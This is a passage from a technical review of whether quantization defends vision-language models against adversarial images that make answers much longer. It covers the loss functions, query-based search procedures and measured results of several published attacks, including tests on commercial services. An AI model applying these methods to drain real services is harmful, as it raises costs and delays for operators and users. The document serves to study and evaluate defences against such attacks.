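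On the language model BLOOM-176B, LLM.int8() took 253 ms per token for a single request, compared with 239 ms at 16 bits on the same eight graphics processors. The 8-bit model also fitted on three processors, where it took 247 ms. Multiplying time by the number of processors gives 741 processor-milliseconds per token instead of 1,912, so an operator could use 61% less processor time per token, even though answers would arrive no sooner.

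### Whether quantization changes answer length

These calculations assume that quantization does not change answer length. Several recent studies tested this assumption with non-adversarial prompts on text-only reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering.

Lian and colleagues rounded the weights of two Qwen3 models and measured the length of their chains of thought on six benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and general reasoning. With 4-bit weights, the average increase in length ranged from 3.7% to 43%, depending on the model and rounding method. Plain rounding to the nearest level caused the largest increases, while more careful methods kept them below 15%. With 3-bit weights, the average increase ranged from 19% to 292%. The largest increase, from quantization alone, was more than twice the 125% caused by the example attack. Each benchmark had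 at most 100 questions, so changes of a few per cent may be due to chance.

*Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) reports that output lengths stayed close to those of the unquantized models with 4-bit weights, or with weights, activations and stored results from earlier tokens all at 8 bits. Outputs grew longer with 3-bit weights or with all three at 4 bits, especially in small models. These results largely agree with those of Lian and colleagues if we exclude plain rounding.

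Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, found the same pattern and looked for its cause. On a set of mathematics problems, rounding a 1.5-billion-parameter model's weights to 3 bits with AWQ lengthened its average reasoning from 5,200 tokens to 23,400 and reduced its accuracy from 85.6% to 47.0%. In 52% of its failures, the 3-bit model had reached the correct answer and then abandoned it, compared with 26% at full precision.

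They compared the two versions' next-token probabilities after the same text. The versions differed most where the full-precision model was already uncertain, and the differences often involved words that reopen the question, such as "wait" and "alternatively". When Lotfi and colleagues lowered the scores of 50 hesitation tokens, the reasoning became 12–23% shorter on average, usually with no loss of accuracy. Lowering the scores of 50 random tokens had almost no effect. This is fairly strong evidence that hesitation causes part of the extra length.

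Crude rounding can push a model close to its length limit without any attacker. *STEPQuant* (2026) studies models that carry a running summary of the text, called a recurrent state, from one token to the next. When the state was rounded to 4 bits with evenly spaced levels, a Kimi model averaged 63,400 tokens on one mathematics competition and 64,220 on another, just below the limit of 65,536, and solved almost nothing. The paper's own rounding method kept lengths close to those with an unrounded state, so the number of bits alone does not determine how long the outputs become.

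Longer answers can cancel the speed gained from quantization. In one test by Lian and colleagues, a 4-bit model took 292 seconds to finish a benchmark that the original finished in 285. Suppose that in the example attack, quantization makes the model generate tokens 1.3 times as fast but lengthens every answer by 10%. The clean answer then takes as long as 338 full-precision tokens and the attacked one as long as 762. Quantization saves 15% of the time, down from 23% if the answers had stayed the same length, and the attacked answer still takes 2.25 times as long as the clean one.

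Delays can grow faster than output length on a busy server. Lian and colleagues varied the length of a model's reasoning on a server that handled 64 requests at a time. Making the reasoning 10% longer raised the 90th-percentile wait for the first visible word from 1,050 to 1,400 seconds. An attack that lengthens answers could presumably cause similar congestion at any precision.

A short caption leaves less room for this kind of hesitation, so these results are more relevant to VLMs that reason at length before answering.

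### Answer-lengthening attacks on quantized models

No published study appears to have tested whether an image designed to lengthen answers still works on a VLM with quantized weights or activations. QuantAttack tested an 8-bit GIT model, but its aim was not to lengthen the model's answers. Wang and colleagues and Xing and colleagues also tested quantization, but they probably rounded pixel values rather than weights or activations.

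An attack on text-only models gives some idea of what rounding might disturb. *Chatter Attack* (Miao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) adds a computed string to the prompt to make a reasoning model begin with a phrase expressing doubt and keep reconsidering. At its strongest, it made answers to school mathematics problems 31.5 times as long.

Miao and colleagues found, however, that a doubtful opening did not always keep the model going. In failed attacks, the model gave little weight to the opening phrase later in the answer. If images that lengthen answers depend on a similar lasting influence, rounding errors might weaken it and let the model stop sooner. They might also add to the hesitation that Lotfi and colleagues observed, so the overall effect on a VLM is unknown until someone measures clean and attacked answers at each precision.

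## Quantization reported as ineffective: VLMInferSlow

Wang and colleagues found quantization ineffective against VLMInferSlow. This attack only queries the model, but its aims come from two earlier attacks that need the model's parameters. The way these attacks lengthen an answer affects how easily rounding could disturb them.

### Delaying the end of the answer

*NICGSlowDown* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2022) attacked captioning models much smaller than current VLMs. The attack lowers the scores of the end-of-sequence token and of the words the model would normally write. It raised response time by up to 483.86%, to almost six times the normal time.

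The usual words matter because each token depends on the ones before it. Suppose a model writes "a man sitting on a bench" and then gives the end-of-sequence token a probability of 95%, with 3% for the next most likely token. Under greedy decoding, the model still stops if an attack lowers the 95% to 50%, because the end-of-sequence token is still the most probable. But if the attack changes an earlier word, the model is continuing a different sentence, and the end-of-sequence token may be much less probable.

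Gao, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Inducing High Energy-Latency of Large Vision-Language Models with Verbose Images*, adapted this idea to VLMs. Many VLMs pick words partly at random, so an attacker cannot rely on lowering the scores of particular words. The attack, Verbose Images, instead minimises a weighted sum of three quantities:

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(\text{EOS}), \qquad \mathcal{L}_2 = \sum_{i=1}^{N} D_{\text{KL}}(p_i \,\|\, U), \qquad \mathcal{L}_3 = -\left\|[g_1; g_2; \ldots; g_N]\right\|_*$$

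Here $p_i$ is the model's probability distribution over its vocabulary at position $i$, and $N$ is the length of the answer. $\mathcal{L}_1$ is the average probability of the end-of-sequence token. $\mathcal{L}_2$ measures how far each distribution is from the uniform distribution $U$, so minimising it makes the model less certain of every word. $\mathcal{L}_3$ uses the hidden states $g_i$, the vectors that represent each token inside the model. The nuclear norm $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and it is larger when the vectors point in different directions. Two identical vectors of length 1 have a nuclear norm of about 1.41, while two perpendicular ones have a norm of 2. Minimising $\mathcal{L}_3$ therefore pushes the model towards more varied text.

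Gao and colleagues ran 1,000 steps of PGD on each image, with changes of at most 8 brightness levels, and capped answers at 512 tokens. The table gives the average answer length in tokens for 1,000 MS-COCO images.

| Model | Clean | Random noise | NICGSlowDown | Verbose Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 10.0 | 10.0 | 179.4 | 318.7 |
| BLIP-2 | 8.8 | 9.6 | 103.5 | 226.7 |
| InstructBLIP | 63.8 | 62.8 | 93.7 | 140.4 |
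| MiniGPT-4 | 45.3 | 45.2 | 232.8 | 321.4 |

Gao and colleagues report that their images made the average answer across all four models 7.87 times as long on MS-COCO and 8.56 times as long on ImageNet. For individual models on MS-COCO, the factor ranges from 2.2 for InstructBLIP to 32 for BLIP.

Of the three aims, making the model uncertain produced the longest answers on BLIP-2 when used alone, averaging 140 tokens, compared with 119 for lowering the probability of the end-of-sequence token and 104 for varying the hidden states. A defence that restored the normal probability of stopping after each sentence might therefore still leave the model generating one sentence after another.

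Much smaller perturbations also worked. With a limit of 2 brightness steps, BLIP-2 wrote 92 tokens on average, ten times its normal length. The average rose to 141 tokens at 4 steps and 287 at 32. The attack might therefore still work against a defence that only shrank the perturbation to a quarter of its size. However, an image optimised for 8 steps and then weakened would probably do worse than one optimised for 2 steps from the start.

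Attacked images tended to produce either very long answers or short ones, a split that these averages don't show. Some answers were short because the attack failed, and others because it disrupted the model so much that the output was an apology for being unable to describe the image. For BLIP-2, the standard deviation of answer length was 171 tokens, three-quarters of the mean. A test of a defence therefore needs many images and would be more informative if it also reported how many answers stayed long.

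### Attacking through queries

Wang and colleagues wanted an attack that works without the model's parameters. They first tried images that NICGSlowDown and Verbose Images had computed on other models, but these images had little effect on Flamingo and Florence, and only a small one on BLIP and GIT. VLMInferSlow instead queries the target model directly and searches for a perturbation $\delta$ that maximises

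$$\mathcal{L}(\delta) = N - 0.5 \sum_{i=1}^{N} 0.1^{\,N-i}\, p_i(\text{EOS}) - \frac{0.1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} D_{\text{KL}}(\tilde{p}_i \,\|\, U)$$

The first term is the length of the answer. The second penalises a high probability of stopping, mainly near the end of the answer, because each position counts a tenth as much as the one after it. The third rewards uncertainty, as in Verbose Images, but uses only the 100 most likely tokens at each position, with their probabilities $\tilde{p}_i$ rescaled to add up to 1.

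Length alone is hard to optimize because it changes in whole tokens. If a small change to the image lowers the final probability of stopping from 0.9 to 0.7, the answer may stay the same. The second term still rises by 0.1, so the attacker can see that the change was in the right direction.

To find that direction, the attacker adds random noise $\mu_j$ to the image, subtracts the same noise from it, and compares the two scores:

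$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{q} \sum_{j=1}^{q} \frac{\mathcal{L}(\delta + \eta\mu_j) - \mathcal{L}(\delta - \eta\mu_j)}{2\eta}\, \mu_j$$

Wang and colleagues use $q = 5$ noise patterns and a noise level of $\eta = 0.1$. If adding a pattern gives a score of 12 and subtracting it gives 9, the pattern has a weight of 3/0.2 = 15 in the sum, so the attacker moves the image towards it. A pattern that lowers the score has a negative weight. Each step takes ten queries, so the full 500-step search takes 5,000 queries per image.

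The second and third terms need the model's output probabilities. Wang and colleagues consider this realistic because, they say, most commercial providers return these probabilities. Hiding them would weaken the attack but not stop it. On Flamingo, a search that used only the answer's length still made answers 64% longer, about half the increase from the full attack.

The main experiments used four models, with 1,000 images from each dataset and greedy decoding.

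| Model | Length, MS-COCO | Latency, MS-COCO | Energy, MS-COCO | Length, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flamingo | +128.5% | +105.6% | +115.2% | +103.4% |
| BLIP | +72.0% | +55.0% | +65.4% | +74.4% |
| GIT | +75.9% | +66.7% | +78.6% | +93.9% |
| Florence | +52.0% | +42.4% | +51.5% | +47.4% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that VLMInferSlow is about as effective as attacks with full access to the model. On BLIP with MS-COCO, for example, they measured an increase of 125% for Verbose Images and 72% for their own attack. But Gao and colleagues had reported that Verbose Images lengthened BLIP's answers by about 3,080% on the same dataset. Part of the gap probably arises because Wang and colleagues ran Verbose Images for 50 optimisation steps instead of 1,000. Yet on BLIP-2, Verbose Images already made answers eight times as long after 100 steps. A lower cap on answer length could also explain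 the gap, but Wang and colleagues do not state their cap.

### The quantization test

Wang and colleagues tested quantization on one model, Flamingo, and one dataset, MS-COCO. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other two.

| Measure | Increase without quantization | Increase with quantization | Share of the increase removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 128.47% | 124.36% | 3.2% |
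| Latency | 105.56% | 101.07% | 4.3% |
| Energy | 115.19% | 110.25% | 4.3% |

Latency and energy depend mostly on length, so the three rows are roughly one finding. If the clean answers were the same in both columns, quantization made the attacked answers only 1.8% shorter. Switching from greedy decoding to beam search, which tracks several candidate answers at once, lowered the length increase slightly more than quantization did, to 123.58%.

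Caption quality is further evidence. BLEU measures how much a caption overlaps with captions written by people. Flamingo scored 0.21 on clean images and 0.15 on attacked ones, with or without quantization. If quantization had restored the normal captions, the score should have risen towards 0.21. Because the scores are given to only two decimal places, quantization could have recovered about a sixth of the loss without changing the reported score, but hardly more, unless it also made the captions worse.

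### Chance and the clean baseline

Wang and colleagues give no standard deviations or confidence intervals, so it is unclear whether quantization had any effect. If the attacked answers varied as much relative to their mean as BLIP-2's did under Verbose Images, the standard error with 1,000 images would be about 2.4% of the mean, more than the 1.8% difference. Wang and colleagues presumably used the same images in both conditions, which would make the comparison more precise.

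However, a large effect would have been detectable despite random variation. If quantization had removed half of the added tokens, the answers to attacked images would have been 28% shorter, a change more than ten times that standard error.

Wang and colleagues also do not say whether they quantized the clean images, which could matter. In their own comparison, JPEG compression shortened Flamingo's answers to clean images by 7.9%, and random noise shortened them by 4.2%. Suppose quantization also shortened the clean answers by 4.2%, and that the 124.36% compares quantized attacked images with unquantized clean ones. Measured against quantized clean images, the increase would then be

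$$\frac{2.2436}{0.958} - 1 \approx 134\%$$

which is higher than without the defence. If the clean images behind the 124.36% were already quantized, the same assumption would mean that attacked answers became about 6% shorter instead of 1.8%. Neither possibility turns quantization into a strong defence on Flamingo. On GIT, however, random noise shortened answers to clean images by 18% on MS-COCO and lengthened them by 43% on ImageNet, so there the choice of baseline could decide whether a defence appears to work.

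### How coarse the rounding was

Wang and colleagues do not state the bit depth they used, which is the most important missing detail. They cite the feature-squeezing paper, which tested depths from 1 to 7 bits, and their released code may record the setting. A test at 6 or 7 bits would be weak evidence about coarser rounding, because the backdoor attack on PandaGPT survived 6-bit rounding but failed at 4 bits until the attacker adapted.

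The size of the perturbation gives some idea of what each bit depth would have done. On MS-COCO, the attacked images for Flamingo were at an average $L_2$ distance of 10.12 from the originals. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the root-mean-square change over the 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 image is

$$\frac{10.12}{\sqrt{150{,}528}} \approx 0.026 \approx \frac{6.7}{255}$$

This may not be the right scale. Wang and colleagues define their images on a range from 0 to 1, but on that scale the JPEG images in the same comparison, with a distance of 123.49, would differ from the originals by 81 brightness steps per value, far more than one would expect from compression. They may have measured distances after the usual preprocessing for CLIP (the image encoder in this version of Flamingo), which divides pixel values by about 0.27. The attack's changes would then average only about 1.8 brightness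 steps.

The next table shows how many values would cross a rounding threshold on each scale, assuming every value moves by the average amount and pixel values are spread evenly between levels.

| Bits | Gap between levels (brightness steps) | Values that change, 6.7-step perturbation | Values that change, 1.8-step perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 | all | 44% |
| 5 | 8.2 | 81% | 22% |
| 4 | 17.0 | 39% | 11% |
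| 3 | 36.4 | 18% | 5% |

Even in the least favourable case, 5% of the values is more than 7,000. Rounding roughly preserves the average shift, so an attack that uses many pixels could still work at any of these depths. The perturbation size is therefore not enough to determine which depth Wang and colleagues used.

The attacker could also have used a stronger perturbation, since the search allowed an $L_2$ distance of up to 64, more than six times the average distance of the finished images. If rounding had weakened the attack, a longer search might have compensated with larger changes, although these are easier for people to see.

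### Why the attack may tolerate rounding

VLMInferSlow's search method may make its images unusually resistant to rounding. The attacker never asks how well the current image works by itself. Each score comes from an image with added noise, so the search maximises the average score over noisy versions:

$$J(\delta) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[\mathcal{L}(\delta + \eta\mu)\right]$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, the noise has a standard deviation of 25.5 brightness steps if pixel values run from 0 to 1, or about 7 if they are on CLIP's scale. Rounding to 4 bits adds a root-mean-square error of 4.9 steps. On either scale, the search tends to select perturbations that still work under noise larger than the 4-bit rounding error.

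Carlini–Wagner images, which 4-bit rounding often undid, differ greatly because their changes are only just large enough to fool the model. If this explanation is right, Wang and colleagues tested quantization on an attack it was poorly suited to stop, and it might do better against images computed precisely from the model's gradient. The explanation is uncertain, however, because the search averages only ten noisy images per step and rounding error is less random than noise, especially in smooth areas. A simple test would be to add random noise to the finished images and measure whether the answers stay long.

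The same noise would help an attacker search against a service that already rounds its inputs. VLMInferSlow's noise is large enough to push about three-quarters of the pixel values across a 4-bit threshold, or a third of them on CLIP's scale, whereas ZOO uses tiny changes. The model's output would therefore still change with the noise, and the attacker could use those changes to estimate which way to change the image.

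Wang and colleagues do not say whether they applied quantization during the search for adversarial images or only to the finished images. If they applied it only afterwards, the images still worked against a defence that was absent during the search, and an attacker who queried the quantized model could probably do at least as well. If they applied it during the search, the test is closer to what an operator would face, but it does not show whether quantization stops images made for an undefended model.

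### A small model and a possible ceiling

This version of Flamingo uses OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million parameters. Most VLMs in use today are far larger. Wang and colleagues also attacked LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and MiniGPT-4, increasing answer length on MS-COCO by 79%, 61% and 47% respectively, but they did not test quantization on these models. Their attack worked best on Flamingo, so quantization may have had the least chance of returning that model's answers to normal.

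A low cap on answer length could also have concealed a real effect. Suppose a model stops with a constant probability of 10% at each token on clean images, an attack lowers this to 0.2%, and a defence brings it back up to 0.5%. With a stopping probability of $p$ and a cap of $C$ tokens, the average length is

$$\frac{1 - (1-p)^C}{p}$$

| Cap | Clean | Attacked | Attacked, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
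| 25 tokens | 9.3 | 24.4 | 23.6 |
| 1,000 tokens | 10.0 | 432 | 199 |

With the low cap, the defence looks useless because it reduces the length increase only from 163% to 154%, but with the high cap it removes more than half of the added tokens. This is only an illustration, since Wang and colleagues do not state their cap. A low cap would also help to explain why Verbose Images did so much worse in their experiments than in the original paper.

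The test therefore shows only that an unspecified amount of rounding, probably of pixel values, did not noticeably shorten the answers of one small model under one attack that is likely to tolerate noise. Wang and colleagues say they explored defences only to a limited extent. Xing and colleagues later found a much larger effect with a different attack and model.

### Stronger attacks without a quantization test

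It would be more useful to know how quantization affects attacks that push answers to the length limit, but neither Gao and colleagues nor Luo and colleagues tested it. The only defence Gao and colleagues considered was a lower cap on answer length. Lowering the cap from 512 tokens to 128 reduced BLIP-2's average answer under attack from 227 tokens to 62, but they rejected the defence as impractical.

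Verbose-Text Induction, an attack by Luo and colleagues, first uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write prompts that make the target model generate long outputs. It then alters the image until its visual tokens resemble the tokens of such a prompt. LLaVA-1.5 and BLIP-2 generated the maximum of 1,024 tokens for every attacked image, and InstructBLIP averaged 1,014, up from about 12. In a test that apparently used InstructBLIP, perturbations of at most 2 brightness steps still produced an average of 380 tokens.

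Rounding might disturb this attack more than it disturbed VLMInferSlow. The attacker has to match many visual tokens to particular targets, and precise targeting may have made the PandaGPT attack vulnerable to rounding. But a partial match may be enough to make a model produce overly long output, so the comparison with the PandaGPT attack is only suggestive.

*Resource Consumption Red-Teaming for Large Vision-Language Models* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes RECITE, an attack that makes the model repeat itself (called RECALLED in another version of the paper). The attacker takes the model's normal answer up to the first punctuation mark, repeats the last word five times, and computes an image that makes the model produce this text. If the normal answer begins "A dog on a sofa", the target is "A dog on a sofa sofa sofa sofa sofa sofa". The model then usually keeps repeating the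 word. On seven models, average answer length rose from between 34 and 197 tokens to more than 2,000.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues tested whether two kinds of filter would detect the attack. One measures how unnatural the prompt's wording is, and the other asks a language model whether the prompt looks like an attack. Neither detected it, which is unsurprising because the prompt is harmless and the perturbation is in the image.

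In RECITE, the attacker optimises only a short, repetitive opening, yet the model continues for about 2,000 tokens, so much of the extra length probably comes from the repetition itself. The image may also contribute, because it stays in the model's input throughout. An experimenter could separate the two influences by giving the model the repetitive opening with the clean image and seeing whether it stops.

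If the attack depends on the opening of the output, rounding has to work before the model starts repeating itself. The attacker may need fairly precise control to produce an exact opening, so coarse rounding could prevent the loop on many images. An attacker with the model's parameters could then include the rounding in the optimisation, as in the PandaGPT attack.

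## Quantization reported to weaken the attack: ChronoPatch

Xing and colleagues found that quantization weakened ChronoPatch, an attack that brings answers close to the length limit. On Qwen3-VL-8B, quantization reduced the length increase from 111% to 45%, whereas Wang and colleagues had seen almost no change on Flamingo. ChronoPatch alters only a small part of the picture. It also needs less information than VLMInferSlow, because the attacker sees the finished answer but not the token scores.

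### Finding a patch from answer length alone

The attacker starts with 100 random candidates. Each is a set of small, randomly coloured patches, placed mostly near the centre of the image and covering at most 5% of it in total. The attacker pastes each candidate into the image, sends the resulting image to the model and counts the tokens in the answer. The attacker keeps the 32 candidates that produced the longest answers and replaces the other 68 with new ones, made by combining pairs of the 32 and randomly changing the patches' colours and positions. The search ends when an answer reaches the length limit, or after 500 rounds.

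On Qwen3-VL-8B, this search reached the limit of 1,024 tokens for 95.8% of images and took 961 queries on average. Purely random search succeeded on 63% of images, so patches that work are apparently not rare. Larger models were harder to attack. Within 500 queries, the search succeeded on 92% of images for the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL but on only 36% for the 32-billion-parameter version.

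A patch of random colours is easy to see, so the attacker then makes it fainter while keeping the answer long. If $M$ is 1 inside the patches and 0 elsewhere, the attacker looks for the smallest change $\Delta$ that still produces an answer of at least $\tau$ tokens:

$$\min_{\Delta} \|M \odot \Delta\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(x + M \odot \Delta) \geq \tau, \qquad \tau = \gamma\, L(x)$$

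The ratio $\gamma$ is 2 for Qwen3-VL and InternVL3, and 1.3 for BLIP and LLaVA-1.5. If Qwen3-VL writes 400 tokens about the clean image and 1,024 about the patched one, the threshold is 2 × 400 = 800 tokens. If the patch produces 900 tokens at half strength and 600 at quarter strength, the attacker tries strengths in between until the answer barely reaches the threshold.

At that boundary, the attacker tries 128 small random changes $v_b$ inside the patches. Each gets a label $\phi_b$, which is +1 if the answer stays above the threshold and −1 if it doesn't. With $\bar{\phi}$ as the average label, the estimated direction of change is

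$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{128} \sum_{b=1}^{128} (\phi_b - \bar{\phi})\, v_b$$

The attacker moves along this line in whichever direction brings the image closer to the original, then searches for the boundary again. After about 1,000 such queries, the average $L_2$ norm of the change on Qwen3-VL was 10.36, compared with 25.07 for HopSkipJump, the standard method this phase builds on. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that people may still be able to see the patches.

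### Results without a defence

The next table gives the results on MS-COCO, with greedy decoding and a limit of 512 tokens for BLIP and 1,024 for the other models.

| Model | Attacked answer (tokens) | Length | Latency | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-Large | 29.9 | +47.9% | +47.9% | +41.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 185.2 | +45.2% | +47.1% | +43.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 938.1 | +132.5% | +142.4% | +129.6% |
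| InternVL3-8B | 1,022.4 | +319.6% | +293.3% | +249.7% |

The BLIP figure looks too high. Other results in the same comparison imply that BLIP's clean answers average about 22.7 tokens, which would make the increase about 32%. The lengths and percentages are consistent for the other three models.

Part of the added text is repetition. Xing and colleagues measure this with rep-4, the share of four-token sequences in an answer that repeat an earlier one. Rep-4 rose from 0.4% to 29.5% on Qwen3-VL and from 8.1% to 65.8% on InternVL3, but stayed below 3% on BLIP and LLaVA.

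The attack also lengthened answers from three commercial services, with at most 500 queries for each. Length rose by 81.5% on ChatGPT-5, 42.4% on Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 37.6% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, while response times were 2.25, 1.82 and 2.29 times as long. If the linear cost formula holds, the extra tokens cannot account for all of the delay, because Claude's answers, at 1.376 times the length, should take at most 1.376 times as long to produce. Network conditions and server load may explain the rest, so the length figures are more reliable. Xing and colleagues did not test any defence on these services.

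### Four ways of disturbing the image

The test covered only Qwen3-VL and compared quantization with three other ways of altering the image before the model receives it. Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) explains that JPEG compression works much like a blur that acts on fine detail. Random resizing and padding changes the image's size slightly and adds a border. In the version that *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (2026) describes, the defender resizes the image to between 299 and 331 pixels a side, places it on a black 331-by-331 canvas and resizes the result to fit the model.

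The last column of the table follows from the length increases.

| Transformation | Length increase | Latency increase | Share of added tokens removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 110.68% | 142.42% | – |
| Random resizing and padding | 67.88% | 74.57% | 39% |
| JPEG compression | 59.24% | 67.13% | 46% |
| Gaussian blur | 56.03% | 61.05% | 49% |
| Quantization | 45.48% | 49.65% | 59% |

Quantization was the most effective defence tested, but much of the attack's effect remained. Qwen3-VL's answers average about 403 tokens without the attack, so a 45% increase still adds about 184 tokens per answer.

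The ranking is hard to interpret because Xing and colleagues do not state the strength of any of the four transformations, including the bit depth of the quantization. A stronger blur might have outperformed quantization. They also do not report confidence intervals or the number of images they used. If the lengths of attacked answers had a standard deviation of 300 tokens, the standard error would be about 7 percentage points with 100 images and about 2 with 1,000. The 10.5-point gap between quantization and blur could therefore be due to chance with 100 images, but probably not with 1,000.

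The averages also don't show whether quantization shortens every attacked answer somewhat, or stops the attack completely on some images and leaves it intact on others. In the second case, 41% of the images would keep their full effect (45.48 divided by 110.68), and an attacker who could test images against quantization would use those.

It is also unclear whether the clean images went through the transformations. For JPEG this hardly matters, because in the main experiments JPEG shortened Qwen3-VL's answers to clean MS-COCO images by only 1.6%. There is no such figure for quantization. If quantization shortened clean answers by 6.5%, as random noise did, and the comparison used unquantized clean images, the 45% increase would be about 56% when measured against quantized clean images.

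### A baseline that does not match

Without a defence, the length increase in this test is 110.68%, but it is 132.53% in the main results for the same model and dataset. Xing and colleagues do not explain the difference. The 110.68% figure also appears in their measurements of repetition and as the result for patches covering 3% of the image instead of 5%.

The latency figures suggest that the undefended row combines results from two sets of images. Its latency increase of 142.42% is the same as in the main results, where the answers were longer. Latency rose 1.29 times as much as length in the undefended row, compared with 1.09 to 1.13 times in the four rows with a transformation and 1.07 times in the main results.

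If 132.53% is the right baseline, quantization removed 66% of the added tokens instead of 59%. If 110.68% is right, the latency without a defence was probably lower than 142.42%, and the transformations reduced latency by less than the table shows. Quantization has a substantial effect either way.

The two figures may come from different phases of the attack. The 938-token average in the main results equals the average Xing and colleagues report for the first phase alone. The second phase lets answers shrink to no less than twice the length of the clean ones, an increase of 100%, and 110.68% is just above that. So the transformation test may have used images refined in the second phase, though the match with the 3% patches suggests another possible origin.

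### Defences that act while the model writes

Xing and colleagues also tested two defences that change how the model generates text and leave the image unaltered. A repetition penalty lowers the score of every token the model has already used, here by a factor of 1.2. Repetition-aware early stopping monitors the last 128 tokens and ends the answer if their rep-4 exceeds 30%. Both tests used 100 pairs of clean and attacked images per model, with patches from the first phase that had not been made fainter.

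These results are reductions in the length of attacked answers. By the same measure, quantization shortened attacked answers by 31% ($1 - 1.4548/2.1068 \approx 0.31$), or by 37% with the higher baseline. The comparison is rough because the images may have come from different phases.

| Defence | Attacked answers shorter by, Qwen3-VL | Attacked answers shorter by, InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | 20% | not tested |
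| JPEG compression | 24% | not tested |
| Gaussian blur | 26% | not tested |
| Early stopping | 26.77% | 36.02% |
| Quantization | 31% | not tested |
| Repetition penalty | 45.40% | 66.27% |

The repetition penalty shortened attacked answers most, but it also changed 94 of the 100 clean answers on Qwen3-VL and 51 on InternVL3. Their average length fell by only 3.9% on Qwen3-VL and rose by only 7.0% on InternVL3. Xing and colleagues did not measure whether the changed answers were worse, and they do not report how many clean answers quantization changed, so the side effects of the two defences cannot be compared. If the answers for these images had the same average lengths as those in the main experiments, attacked answers on both models would still be about 32% longer than clean ones with the penalty in place.

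Early stopping ended only 29 of the 100 attacked answers on Qwen3-VL. This would match the average rep-4 of 29.5% if about three in ten answers were almost pure repetition and the rest were long but varied. A detector that looks for loops would miss the varied answers.

The InternVL3 result is harder to understand. Early stopping ended 26 of the 100 answers and reportedly reduced the average length by 36%, so those 26 must have been shortened by an average of 1.39 times the original average length. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, that is possible only if the original average was below 740, yet InternVL3 averaged 1,022 tokens in the main experiments. Either these 100 images were unusually weak attacks or one of the figures is wrong.

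All the tests on open models used greedy decoding with no control on repetition. The developers of Qwen3-VL instead recommend choosing tokens partly at random, with a temperature of 0.7 and a presence penalty of 1.5, which subtracts a fixed amount from the score of any token already used. *Plan-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of planning ability, runs the 8-billion-parameter model with these settings. An operator who follows the recommendation already has something similar to the repetition penalty. The attack may then be weaker even before quantization, and quantization might reduce the remaining effect by more or less than it did in the tests.

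Random sampling alone is probably not enough to stop such attacks. On Flamingo, Wang and colleagues measured length increases of 113% and 130% with two common sampling methods, compared with 128% under greedy decoding.

### Why the two tests disagree

Quantization removed 3% of the added tokens in one test and 59% in the other. The tests differ in the attack, the model, the dataset sample and possibly the amount of rounding. Nobody has varied these one at a time, so the explanations below are all partly conjecture.

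Bit depth could account for the whole gap. Neither group states the depth it used, and the unadapted backdoor attack on PandaGPT worked at one bit depth but failed at another only two bits away. If Wang and colleagues rounded to 6 or 7 bits and Xing and colleagues to 3 or 4, a similar difference in their results would be unsurprising. There is no evidence that they did, but the original code should show which depths they used.

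The use of a patch is a less convincing explanation, because it seems likely to make the attack survive quantization better. ChronoPatch's change on Qwen3-VL has almost the same $L_2$ norm (10.36 after 1,000 refinement queries) as VLMInferSlow's on Flamingo (10.12), but it is concentrated in a twentieth of the image. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, the values inside the patches would move by about 30 brightness steps on average, compared with at most 7 for the whole-image change. In a 640 by 480 image, a common size in MS-COCO, they would still move by about 12. Large changes to a few pixels usually survive rounding better than faint changes to many, as Xu and colleagues found on handwritten digits. A patch might be more fragile for some other reason, such as reaching the language model through only a few visual tokens, but no experiment tests this.

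Flamingo is also far smaller than Qwen3-VL-8B, and it writes short captions rather than several hundred tokens. Qwen3-VL's developers also trained it to avoid the kind of failure that the attack exploits. They collected prompts known to cause faults such as excessive repetition, and penalised the model when it responded that way (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). This training clearly does not prevent repetition under attack. It may help the model return to a normal answer more readily once rounding has weakened the attacker's influence, but nobody has measured whether it does.

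Xing and colleagues could have separated the effect of the model from that of the attack by also testing quantization against VLMInferSlow. They ran VLMInferSlow on Qwen3-VL as a baseline, where it lengthened answers by 21%, but applied quantization only to their own attack. If quantization had also failed against VLMInferSlow on Qwen3-VL, the model could not be the main reason for the disagreement.

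The most plausible explanation is that ChronoPatch's images are more fragile than VLMInferSlow's. If the test used refined images, the attacker had weakened each patch until the answer was barely long enough, so almost any disturbance could shorten the answer below the threshold. The same seems true of Carlini–Wagner images, which 4-bit rounding often undid. VLMInferSlow doesn't weaken its images this way, and its noisy search favours changes that tolerate disturbance.

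The other transformations support this explanation. Blur, resizing and JPEG compression alter an image quite differently from rounding, yet each removed between 39% and 49% of the added tokens, as one would expect if the images were sensitive to disturbance in general. Quantization may therefore have no special advantage against this attack.

Even unrefined patches might be fairly fragile. In the first phase, the attacker keeps whichever of many candidates happens to produce the longest answer, without checking whether a slightly different version would do as well. Some of the chosen patches probably depend on exact pixel values, and rounding those values would bring the answers back to a more ordinary length. Xing and colleagues could test both ideas by quantizing the same images before and after refinement.

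Other recent attacks on multimodal models also differ widely in how well they withstand JPEG compression, even where its strength is known. *MissClick* (2026) describes an attack on models that find buttons on a screen and return their coordinates. Compression at quality 75 reduced its success rate from 75% to below 21% on one model and from 73% to below 17% on another. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, the attack on robot models still succeeded in 90% and 100% of cases at quality 10, which is far stronger compression. The attack can therefore matter more than the strength of the defence, although these two attacks also differ in their target models and aims.

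### Searching with the rounding in place

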